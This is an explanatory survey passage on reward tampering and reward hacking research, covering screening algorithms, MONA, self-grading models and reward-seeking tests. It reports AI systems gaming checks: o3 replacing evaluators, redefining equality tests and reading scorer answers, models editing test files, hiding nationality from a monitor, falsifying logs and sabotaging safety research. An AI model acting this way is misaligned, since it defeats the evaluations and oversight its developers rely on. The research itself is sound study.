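The algorithm that Opryshko and colleagues call Modification-Considering Value Learning applies an agent's present values to the question of what it should learn from. An experience here consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Ordinary learners of this type store every experience and train on the collection, so a false reward can teach them to seek more like it. The new algorithm checks experiences first:

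1. A learned reward model predicts the reward. If the prediction is close to the actual reward, the agent stores the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, the algorithm makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It simulates both copies from the same starting states. It scores each simulation by adding up the rewards that the present model predicts, plus the agent's present estimate of the value of what would follow.
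4. If the copy that learned from the experience scores at least as well as the other, the agent stores the experience. If not, the agent discards it and restarts the episode.

In a small grid called Box Moving, the agent should push a box upward, but one cell gives a false reward of 5 points, and the quickest way to keep collecting it moves the box down. A copy of the agent trained on that reward returns to the cell to collect it again. The current reward model has not been trained on the false reward, so the copy scores worse under it and the agent discards the experience. In a variant where collecting the false reward didn't interfere with moving the box up, the agent discarded no experiences.

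Opryshko and colleagues used four grids and three simulated robots. In one grid, a bucket makes all tomatoes look watered. In another, Absent Supervisor, the penalty for taking a shortcut shows up in the reward only when a supervisor is present. A robot arm could earn a false 50 points by holding its tip in a small region for 15 frames. The other two robots, which ran, could trigger sensor faults that inflated their rewards.

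The experiments compared the new algorithm with the ordinary learner it was built on, an "oracle" trained on the true reward, and an agent that stopped learning after its initial training. Over ten runs per task, the new algorithm finished about level with the oracle in all seven tasks, while the ordinary learners exploited the false rewards. The agent that stopped learning did much worse than the oracle on the robots, so refusing all new experience would not have been a good substitute for the algorithm.

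The researchers also tested a much simpler method without the screening step. They froze only the reward model after the initial training and let the agent learn from every experience, using the frozen model's rewards. The simpler method matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks. It failed in Absent Supervisor, where nine of ten runs ended below the oracle's worst run. It also did badly with the tomatoes, but the comparison there wasn't fair because the full algorithm used a special model of the environment. Screening showed a clear advantage in one task, although the researchers expect it to matter more where the initial data are a poorer guide to the true reward.

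They also tried a check that took less computation, comparing the agent before and after a single training step. This did not reliably prevent the problem, because the policy hardly changed until the agent's own estimates had begun to favor the false reward. Storing suspect experiences with a large penalty also worked less well than discarding them, because the penalties stopped the copies from learning the bad behavior and so left less for later checks to detect.

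The algorithm needs several things that a real system may lack:

- **Clean initial data.** Without any initial training, it did no better than the ordinary learner. In Box Moving, 300 steps were enough for every run. The researchers removed the false rewards from the grids for this stage, while random movement was unlikely to trigger them in the robots.
- **A good simulator.** The main experiments used the true dynamics to compare the copies, although a learned model also worked in Box Moving. With the tomatoes, the method succeeded only when the simulation tracked their real condition instead of their appearance.
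- **Restarts.** After a rejection, the agent has to return to a safe starting point.
- **Extra computing time.** Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robots.

The theoretical guarantee depends on how accurately the agent estimates a policy's true return. If its estimates are never off by more than *ε*, accepting an experience makes the trained copy at most 2*ε* worse than the other copy, and the algorithm never rejects an experience that would make it more than 2*ε* better. With *ε* at 5 points, the algorithm could still accept a loss of 10. The guarantee covers one experience at a time, so small losses could add up.

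The check examines what the agent would learn from an experience, so it can catch false rewards whether they come from altered code, inputs or stored scores. It doesn't protect the agent's own estimates, the initial data or the code of the check. It also runs only after the agent has acted, so it can keep the agent from learning to repeat a tampering action but can't prevent the first one.

The objection about guarding a wrong reward applies fully here, and Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated start can entrench bad preferences. If initial training had taught an agent to value rocks, and the designer then began to reward diamonds, a copy that learned from the new rewards would gather diamonds and score badly by the old estimates, so the agent would discard the correction. The designer would have to bypass the check and retrain the estimates directly.

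### Approval one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed the one-step approach for language models. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training scores each action only by its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later:

score of an action = immediate reward + approval

In the earlier example, the agent could put a card in front of its camera and then collect 900 points. Under MONA, those points never count in favor of placing the card, and the overseer's approval of that action depends on what the overseer expects it to achieve. The overseer doesn't have to recognize the card as tampering, as long as placing it doesn't look useful.

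The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model judged whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and programs that passed them but did badly on hidden tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones. The setup was somewhat artificial, since the prompt told the model it was a bad programmer so that training would have room to improve it.

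In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, which passed the nationality to the second step. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality rarely penalized the model. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and its score was about the best possible without knowing the nationality.

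The experiment shows more clearly that ordinary training can produce a hidden code than that monitoring causes one. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the monitor rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third setting was a grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can get reward for two boxes. Agents trained with accurate approval to look only one step ahead pushed in one box. Those that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera. With less accurate approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but looking an intermediate number of steps ahead still gave good results without tampering.

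Approval stops working as a safeguard if it depends on what actually happens next. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's estimate with the result of having a frozen model make the decision. The hidden code returned, because wording that led the frozen model to the right answer now earned high approval.

MONA's main drawback is that the overseer's foresight limits what the agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players at first and later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. MONA will also, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than ordinary training. This is a real loss only if the measure is a good one, and it was not a real loss in the programming task. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems and advised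 improving monitoring first.

The method removes the gain from tampering at any of the five places if the benefit comes in a later step, but not if it comes within the same step. In the programming task, for instance, the model could still write a program that recognized each test and printed the expected answer. Unlike decoupled approval, MONA gives feedback on the action the agent carried out, so an action that corrupts its own approval score can be rewarded. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be very small for a highly capable system.

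Both approval methods largely avoid the conflict between resisting tampering and accepting correction. An agent trained only on the current step gains nothing from preventing a later change to its reward. An overseer who notices a mistake can therefore start approving different actions, although training will reinforce the mistake until then.

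## Models trained on their own grades

Some designers deliberately let a model grade itself, because people are slow and expensive graders and may not know which answers to very hard problems are right. This resembles the small program's self-grading rule, which beat its rivals by always reporting 100. Whether a language model does the same depends on how training uses the grade.

### A model that ranks its own answers

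Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta. They trained it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the grading examples too, but the researchers kept only those that ranked answers the way people had. They then repeated this loop:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
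2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. It grades each answer out of 5, with a point for each of five qualities such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and the program averages the grades.
4. The program pairs the answer with the highest grade and the one with the lowest. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the better one.

After one round, GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the new model's answers better on 55.5 percent of test prompts and the old model's better on 11.7 percent. A second round brought a similar gain. The model also became slightly better at grading. Its comparisons of two answers matched human rankings 78.7 percent of the time before the first round and 81.7 percent after the second. The improvement in grading was the most ambitious part of the claim, because a model that keeps improving as a grader might eventually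 surpass the human data it started from.

Inflating every grade brings no benefit in this loop, because adding a point to each one leaves the order of the answers unchanged. If all four answers get a 5, the program discards the pair and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A biased grader is a bigger danger. The average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues noted that graders tend to favor longer answers. GPT-4 may have the same bias. People also preferred the later models in a blind comparison, but it covered only 50 prompts and the judges were the researchers themselves.

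The researchers called their results preliminary. They had run only two rounds of self-grading, they expected the gains to level off, and they had not studied whether reward hacking could occur. The model also improved little at mathematics. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes the same weakness and has the model grade each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for repeated self-rewarding, but it defines the reward as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives its own answer. This reward measures the model's confidence, which can be high when the answer is wrong.

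### When the grade is the reward

Africa and Ting tested what happens when a higher grade does pay. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The models had to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarize news articles in one sentence. The outside score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from whether the grade set the reward.

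Llama's summaries showed the clearest effect. In the Selfgrade condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews.

In the Honest condition, inflation on summaries was about 0.55, so making the grade the reward accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92. Some of the rest may come from ROUGE, which can give a good summary a low score if its wording differs from the reference. The model also had no reason to grade accurately in this condition, since an inflated grade earned the same reward as a correct one. On arithmetic and film reviews, inflation in the Honest condition was close to zero or negative.

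Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is worse on ambiguous tasks because honest work earns less reward on them. That may be right, but their measure would produce this pattern even if it were wrong. A grade can't exceed 1, so a model that is right 95 percent of the time can inflate its average grade by at most 0.05, while one right 5 percent of the time can inflate it by up to 0.95.

They also proved that inflation is the best strategy under certain assumptions. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and some action, available at every step, always gives an observed reward of 1. Honest work earns at most *r* on average, where *r* is less than 1. The discount factor is again γ.

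- Manipulating the reward at every step is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ).
- Working honestly for one step and then doing whatever is best is worth at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ).
- The difference is at least 1 − *r*, so manipulation always wins.

If *r* is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, manipulation yields a total of 10, and a step of honest work reduces that total to at most 9.8.

Like the theory of planning agents, the proof covers only ideal behavior, and it doesn't imply that accuracy will fall. In the Selfgrade condition, a correct answer with a grade of 1 gets the same reward as nonsense with a grade of 1, so the reward no longer favors either. This could explain why Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest instead that more capable models may treat accuracy and inflation as two sources of reward that add together, but a correct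 answer adds no reward once every grade is 1.

### Rewarding agreement

A model can grade its own solutions to math problems by majority vote instead of writing grades. It solves the same problem many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem. A solution earned 1 point if its answer matched the majority answer and 0 if it didn't.

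With two of the three training sets, the model did about as well on new problems as one trained on the true answers. With the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, its accuracy rose for 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply. After 1,200 steps, it answered every problem with a few incoherent words and the number 1.

This can happen because a model that gives the same answer to every problem always agrees with itself, so it gets full reward whatever the question. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) records the same failure in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent, about what a model would score by answering 1 to every problem.

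He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what majority rewards do to a single problem. If the majority answer has a share *p* of the model's solutions, a full update would raise it to

new *p* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

where *k* is greater than 1 and depends on how far each update may move the model. An actual training step covers only part of this distance. With *k* at 2, an answer that starts with 40 percent of the solutions would have 57 percent after one full update, then 73, 84 and 91. The formula contains nothing about the correct answer. If the 40 percent answer is right, accuracy on that problem heads for 100 percent. If the right answer is one that started with 35 percent, accuracy heads for zero, and the model earns just as much reward.

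Accuracy can therefore rise early in training even if the model learns no new answers. Suppose the model's most common answer is right on 60 of 100 problems. The model solves those 60 half the time and the other 40 a tenth of the time, so its overall accuracy is 34 percent. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60 percent, although it has not learned the answer to any of the other 40. Similarly, when He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using its confidence as the reward, training changed whether its preferred answer was correct on only three of them.

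By this reasoning alone, though, accuracy should level off at 60 percent rather than collapse. The model can end up answering 1 to every problem only if training on one problem affects its answers to others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains collapse mainly by this coupling between problems and finds that collapse depends heavily on the number of problems in the training set. It also finds that another kind of coupling can protect the model, so a larger set doesn't always make collapse more likely.

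### When the gains run out

He et al. compared majority voting with four rewards based on confidence, and tuned the settings for each. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an answer, which favored short answers, and the model's answers became too brief. Two others averaged the model's certainty over all the words, and the model learned to pad its answers with repetition.

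The timing varied widely in experiments with majority voting:

| Source | Model | Training problems | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,398 | Accuracy peaked at 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | About 17,000 | Failed by step 40 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | About 17,000 | Rewards were almost all wrong by step 200 |
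| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 512 or more | Collapsed within 600 steps |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32 or 128 | Stable for all 600 steps |

The step counts aren't directly comparable because the experiments used different settings. But the last two rows come from the same experiment, and they suggest that a small training set prevents collapse. He and colleagues think the model's answers can become unanimous on a few problems without changing much on others.

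A model trained on 32 problems where almost every majority answer was wrong still improved on two other sets of problems. This suggests that a false reward need not do harm. Training may make the model give its most common answer more often, which helps wherever that answer is already right. Some early gains may also come just from learning to present answers in the expected format.

Training on a small set of problems can still lower a model's accuracy on those problems. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small model that adapted to AIME25, a set of competition problems on which its majority answers were nearly always wrong. Its solutions became almost unanimous and its accuracy fell to zero. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a larger model's accuracy on the previous year's problems stopped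 improving at about step 125, soon after agreement among its answers reached its limit.

### A button that satisfies every need

An agent can also reward itself through an internal signal that is meant to help it learn. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, trained agents in small grid worlds where they had to find keys and open doors. Besides the reward for solving the task, each agent had four "needs": to see something new, pick something up, put something down, and open or close a door or open a box. Each need *h* started at 0.5, and the matching event reduced it. The agent's internal reward at each step was the fall in

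*V* = 0.554*h*²(view) + 0.632*h*²(pick up) + 0.966*h*²(put down) + 0.406*h*²(door or box)

A computer search had chosen these weights because agents that used them learned well. *V* starts at about 0.64, which is also the most internal reward an agent can collect in an episode. The agent gets 0.158 for picking up its first object and about 0.10 for opening its first door. In a task called DoorKey, where the agent needs a key to get through a door, these rewards lead it towards the solution.

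Metoyer then retrained the agents on DoorKey with an action that set all four needs to zero. In the comparison runs, the same action did nothing. Each condition had 20 runs, each with a different random seed.

| Measure | Without the reset | With the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate over training | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Seeds that solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Average internal reward per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |
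| Resets in the last tenth of training, as a share of steps | 0.004% | 7.9% |

Before running the test, Metoyer had publicly registered the prediction that learning would collapse. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The search did not protect against this because none of its environments contained the reset. Metoyer therefore recommends that the environments used to choose a reward include any exploits a designer can foresee.

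It is less clear that the agents were wireheading. An agent that chose at random among the seven actions would use the reset on 14.3 percent of steps. These agents used it more often than that early in training, but only about half as often late in training. Their behavior did not resemble that of Olds's rat, which pressed its lever every few seconds. Their choices also remained fairly close to random, while the agents without a working reset had come to strongly favor particular actions. Metoyer had decided in advance to call the behavior "wireheading-like" if performance fell far enough and agents pressed the reset more than once per episode. The agents met both conditions, but Metoyer acknowledges that the second was too weak, since random behavior would also have met it.

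The reset could still do harm at this low rate. An agent that pressed it on 7.9 percent of steps would first do so after about 13 steps on average, and one press collects all the internal reward still available from the needs. Three of the four needs never refill, so picking up the key or opening the door then earns no internal reward. That leaves only the rare reward for solving the whole task to guide the agent. This explanation follows from the formula, but Metoyer did not test it separately. It may be incomplete, because the agents did even worse than others trained on the task reward alone, whose average success rate was 0.286. That comparison used different seeds and was not one of the registered tests.

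An agent could also press the button once, collect its 0.64 and still go on to earn the task reward, which would have given it more in total than pressing and then wandering about. The planning agents in the theory of wireheading abandon a task because tampering yields more reward, whereas most of Metoyer's agents failed to learn a task that would have added to their reward. "Reward tampering" therefore describes the result better than "wireheading", because the reset falsified the needs from which the program computed the reward and damaged learning without making the agents focus on the button.

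### Keeping the grade tied to the task

Self-grading helped in these experiments as long as something that training could not change tied the grade to the quality of the work. Yuan and colleagues relied on human examples and used another model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop each round of training. In Metoyer's grid world, agents without a working reset had to find a real key or door to satisfy their needs. In the Selfgrade condition, nothing tied the reward to the quality of the work, and inflation appeared within 500 rounds.

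Majority voting starts with a connection of this kind, because a model that has learned some mathematics tends to agree with itself more often when it is right. Training then rewards agreement directly, and agreement gradually stops being evidence of a correct answer. Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent this:

- **Stopping early.** They checked the model against known answers to 1 percent of the DAPO problems and stopped when accuracy peaked. This kept most of the gain but set a limit on further training.
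- **Fixing the answers in advance.** The original model voted once on every problem, and training used those answers throughout. The model did about as well as with fresh votes and remained stable.
- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO avoided collapse for three full passes. The researchers think that it could still happen with longer training.

The fixed answers are the most informative of these because they came from the same model and were no more accurate than its first votes. Like Samuel's fixed weight on piece advantage, they worked because they did not change while the rest of the system did. A model that answered 1 to every question would have scored badly against them. They stabilize training, but the model would still learn every mistake in the original vote.

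Correcting a wrong majority requires new information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to answers that pass a check with an outside tool, and finds that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder. Many other methods adjust the vote itself, such as by ignoring uncertain majorities. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), these methods reduce the bias, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

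A model can sometimes check its own answers if checking is much easier than solving. A study by He and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination is hard, but checking it takes only arithmetic. The model's judgments of its own solutions served as the reward. The accuracy of those judgments dropped at around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own errors as a judge, but then recovered, and the model kept getting better at the puzzle. He and colleagues class this as an external reward, although the model in training still gave the verdict. One untuned model also succeeded with only one of the two grading prompts they tried. A calculator would have been a safer judge for this puzzle, but it could not grade summaries, the task on which Africa and Ting found the most inflation.

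## Whether training on a reward teaches a system to alter it

The self-grading models could inflate their rewards because their designers had them grade their own outputs. Most systems train on a score they don't produce themselves and would have to interfere with that score to inflate it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that an advanced agent would do so, but they assume that it already plans to maximize reward. Researchers disagree about whether training produces such an agent.

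### What a reward strengthens

A sceptical argument that became well known in 2022 starts from how training works. When a policy gradient method trains a robot to put toys in a box, the method makes the actions that came before a high score more likely in similar situations. The robot may never observe the score. Training strengthens whatever led it to recognize a toy, pick it up and carry it to the box. If the robot has never pressed the button that releases the reward, training cannot strengthen button-pressing.

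Many different aims can also earn the same score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a game but learned to run to the right instead. Running right presumably led to the coin so often during training that both behaviors earned the same score. An agent that cared only about the score would have done equally well, so the scores did not favor it over the agent that ran right.

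Some learning methods have been proven to eventually find the behavior with the highest reward, even if that behavior is tampering with the reward. These proofs assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. A real robot that did this would soon wreck itself, so the proofs hardly apply to it.

Sceptics add that a robot able to predict the effects of pressing the button might avoid it, because pressing it once would make the robot more likely to press it again, and fewer toys would end up in the box. The realistic agent reasons the same way. But this reasoning gives the robot grounds to avoid the button only if training has already given it a goal that refers to toys.

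### Exploration and prior knowledge

A robot can also discover tampering by accident, because learners act partly at random. If it presses the button once in 10,000 episodes on average, a training run of 100,000 episodes will include about ten presses, and each will make the robot more likely to press again. If it presses only once in a million episodes, the chance of at least one press in the same run is about 10 percent.

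After the first press, the habit still takes time to grow. Suppose a model can work for 1 point or tamper for 10, and that it tampers with probability *p*. Under a basic policy gradient method, the average change in *p* at each update is proportional to

*p*² × (1 − *p*)²

The probability of tampering, *p*, counts twice because a model that rarely tampers rarely gets the reward for it, and because each update changes a very small probability only slightly. When *p* is 10 percent, tampering grows about 80 times as fast as when *p* is 1 percent. Tampering could therefore stay negligible for most of a training run and then quickly become dominant. The sceptics are right about actions a system almost never tries, but their argument is much weaker for actions it tries occasionally.

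Language models can also discover how to tamper with a reward by reasoning about it. Before reinforcement learning begins, they have trained on a great deal of text about tests, graders and rewards. Such a model can work out that a test checks only one number and write a program that prints that number, without having stumbled on the trick before. If the program scores well, training can make the model more likely to repeat the reasoning that produced it, as well as the program itself.

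Asking how the grader will judge an answer could also help with almost every task, whereas knowing how to sort a list helps with sorting problems. Højmark and colleagues expect that more reinforcement learning will favor this strategy for that reason. The sceptical argument works best for agents that start without any concept of a grader.

### Selection, habit and plan

A system can come to tamper by at least three routes, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

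A process that selects without foresight produces variants and keeps those with high scores, as happened with H59 and the programs that deleted GenProg's answer file.

A habit forms when training strengthens an action that came before a reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a harmless case at OpenAI. The company built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT, and this model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. ChatGPT began to mention them often. OpenAI then trained new models on some of those answers, which strengthened the habit. Training can explain this habit without assuming that ChatGPT knew about the reward or wanted it.

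To make a plan aimed at the score, a system must also form some idea of how the grader works and choose an action because of that idea.

A habit should continue for a while even if the system comes to believe that the grader now rewards something else, whereas a plan should change as soon as the belief does. If someone blocks one exploit, a system that plans should look for another. But habit and planning can combine, because training can strengthen a general habit of planning how to raise the score.

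### How o3 altered its scorers

A 2024 experiment at Anthropic suggested that outright tampering would be rare. Researchers tried to lead the company's model, Claude, gradually toward modifying its own reward function, and it did so in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials. Further training can strengthen even a rare action, but researchers can learn little from so few cases about why a model tampers.

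By the following year, tampering was easier to find. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes what happened when METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, gave programming tasks to OpenAI's o3:

- One task asked for a fast program for a graphics chip. The program o3 wrote searched the running scorer for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled a function that the scorer needed to measure the running time, so the program appeared to be almost infinitely fast.
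- In another task, o3 redefined the equality test, so that any comparison between its output and the right answer came out as a match. A heuristic that redefined EQUAL could have defeated Lenat's protected code in the same way.
- In a programming contest task, o3 replaced the evaluator with a function that reported success for every program.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on the large HCAST task set. It was more than 43 times as common on the RE-Bench research tasks, or at least 30 percent of runs, and on one of these tasks o3 did it in every run. The model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have suggested the idea of bypassing it and made that easier. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with a different harness.

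For one task, METR added different instructions to the prompt and ran o3 20 times with each. It counted how often the model's first output described a plan to hack. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Outputs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The code will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

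A difference of 10 percentage points is only two runs out of 20, too few to tell whether any instruction helped or whether the one about the designer's intentions made things worse. The table does show that a plain request not to cheat was far from enough to prevent cheating.

METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these evaluations, so its behavior there suggests a habit learned in training. In one contest task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers from the computer, although they weren't there. METR thought o3 might have learned to do this by being rewarded for hacking in training.

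A fixed habit can't easily explain the redefined equality test, though, because that trick suited one particular scorer, and o3 had to find out which operation the score depended on. The most likely explanation is that training had taught o3 to look for ways around a scorer, and that o3 worked out the details by reading the one it was given.

o3's motive remains uncertain. METR considered whether o3 might treat the tasks as games in which unusual solutions were fair. When METR asked whether its plan for the graphics chip task matched the user's intention, o3 answered no ten times out of ten, which counts against that explanation for this task. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hack was what the user wanted. Even a consistent no is limited evidence, because METR asked after o3 had made the plan, and a model may recognize a plan as cheating when asked without having considered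 this while making it.

### Rewarding a model for cheating

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested the habit route more directly. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, in programming environments where cheating could earn the reward. They then gave it new problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. On one set of these problems, its cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 percent.

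Before this, the researchers had trained other copies of the model to follow a written constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. These copies also learned to cheat. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution while they trained on the programming tasks did not reduce the cheating. They still cheated less than the original model on short written tasks quite unlike the programming environments. This is what one would expect from a habit that training had tied to a certain kind of situation.

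In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for answering harmful requests, but only those phrased as math problems. Reasoning about why the model's rules did not apply came before 92 percent of the harmful answers from models with a constitution, compared with 34 percent of those from the original model after the same training. One argument was that a shiv, an improvised knife, is "just a small weapon". Training can therefore leave a model with both the rewarded behavior and an excuse for it, so its written reasoning is a poor guide to its motive.

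Learning to cheat can also affect behavior that has little to do with tests. Rogero summarizes an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which learning to reward hack greatly increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed these behaviors from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

Telling the model during training that hacking was allowed reduced the spread. A model with this permission is following its instructions when it hacks, even though it may perform the same action for the same reward as a model without permission. If training strengthened only the action, the permission should not have changed behavior elsewhere. Training seems to have also strengthened something broader, perhaps a readiness to do what the developers don't want. Rogero notes that the permission has known gaps and that nobody understands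 very well why it works.

Sabotaging safety research need not earn any reward, so the spread of misconduct is better evidence that a habit can become very general than that a model plans for its reward. These results therefore don't show that the model was acting to get a high score.

Blocking an exploit is a rough test for planning. When the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain ways of using GitHub, a website where programmers share code, their agents tried to get around the block with other commands. The agents were therefore doing more than repeating one learned command, but they may only have had a habit of trying others whenever one fails, which is useful in honest programming too.

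Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. One might expect them to if planning were the main cause. Two comparisons found that more capable models cheated more, with exceptions for one company's models, but another found less reward hacking in more capable models.

### Reasoning about reward

Researchers can also track when a model begins to reason about its grader during training. OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya did this for o3 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how someone might score or supervise a task when the task doesn't include this information. They studied a part of the training that aimed to improve o3's abilities and came before any safety training.

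In tests of the model's alignment, the share of runs in which it wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although its training had included no such tests. Metagaming in general also rose in tests of ability. It rose even in a test where the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often.

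This increase did not always change what the model did. In one test, the model could give a false copy of its survey answers to a safety board. It reasoned more about oversight and reward as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended about where it started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that they could not tell directly from the model's reasoning why it took such actions. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses doubt that the published transcripts show metagaming at all.

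The o3 checkpoints also showed no misaligned behavior on some of the tests from Anthropic's November 2025 study. Successful reward hacking had been rare in this part of o3's training, so a model can reason a great deal about rewards without showing the wider misconduct Anthropic found.

Later safety training had uneven effects. In a test where the model could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of runs, and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In another test, where the model could avoid an unwanted consequence by answering badly on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and misaligned actions from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. The fall in metagaming may mean that the model stopped reasoning about its grader, or only that it stopped writing that reasoning down.

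### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the research organization Apollo Research, found a way to test for planning without relying on what a model writes:

1. They generate two sets of fictional documents. In one set, an automated grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished.
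2. They train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how a model responds.
3. They give both copies the same task and compare their behavior.

The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's. If they described only the grader's preference, a model might follow it because it assumed that users wanted the same thing.

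In the main test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then needs the tool to finish its work. The researchers compared an early and a late checkpoint from the same training run of o3:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
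| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

At the late checkpoint, the probability of a broken promise was 87% with one set of documents and 9% with the other, an odds ratio of about 68. At the early checkpoint, the odds ratio was about 2. A fixed habit of breaking promises should not depend so heavily on the documents, so the late checkpoint is some of the best evidence for the planning route.

Before training on any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise nearly as often as it did after training on the ones that said the grader rewards finishing. It may have started with the assumption that the grader rewards finishing the task. The early checkpoint's results are harder to interpret, because it broke the promise much less often after training on either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general.

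The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 tests, o3 sided more with the grader as training went on, although the increase varied between tests. Its choices changed much less when the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leaders, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents.

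Redwood Research, a safety research organization, had rewarded two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, for passing programming tests, and they learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then used documents to teach the models conflicting beliefs about which kind of loop the grader preferred. Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's choice by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so rewarding one kind of tampering seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

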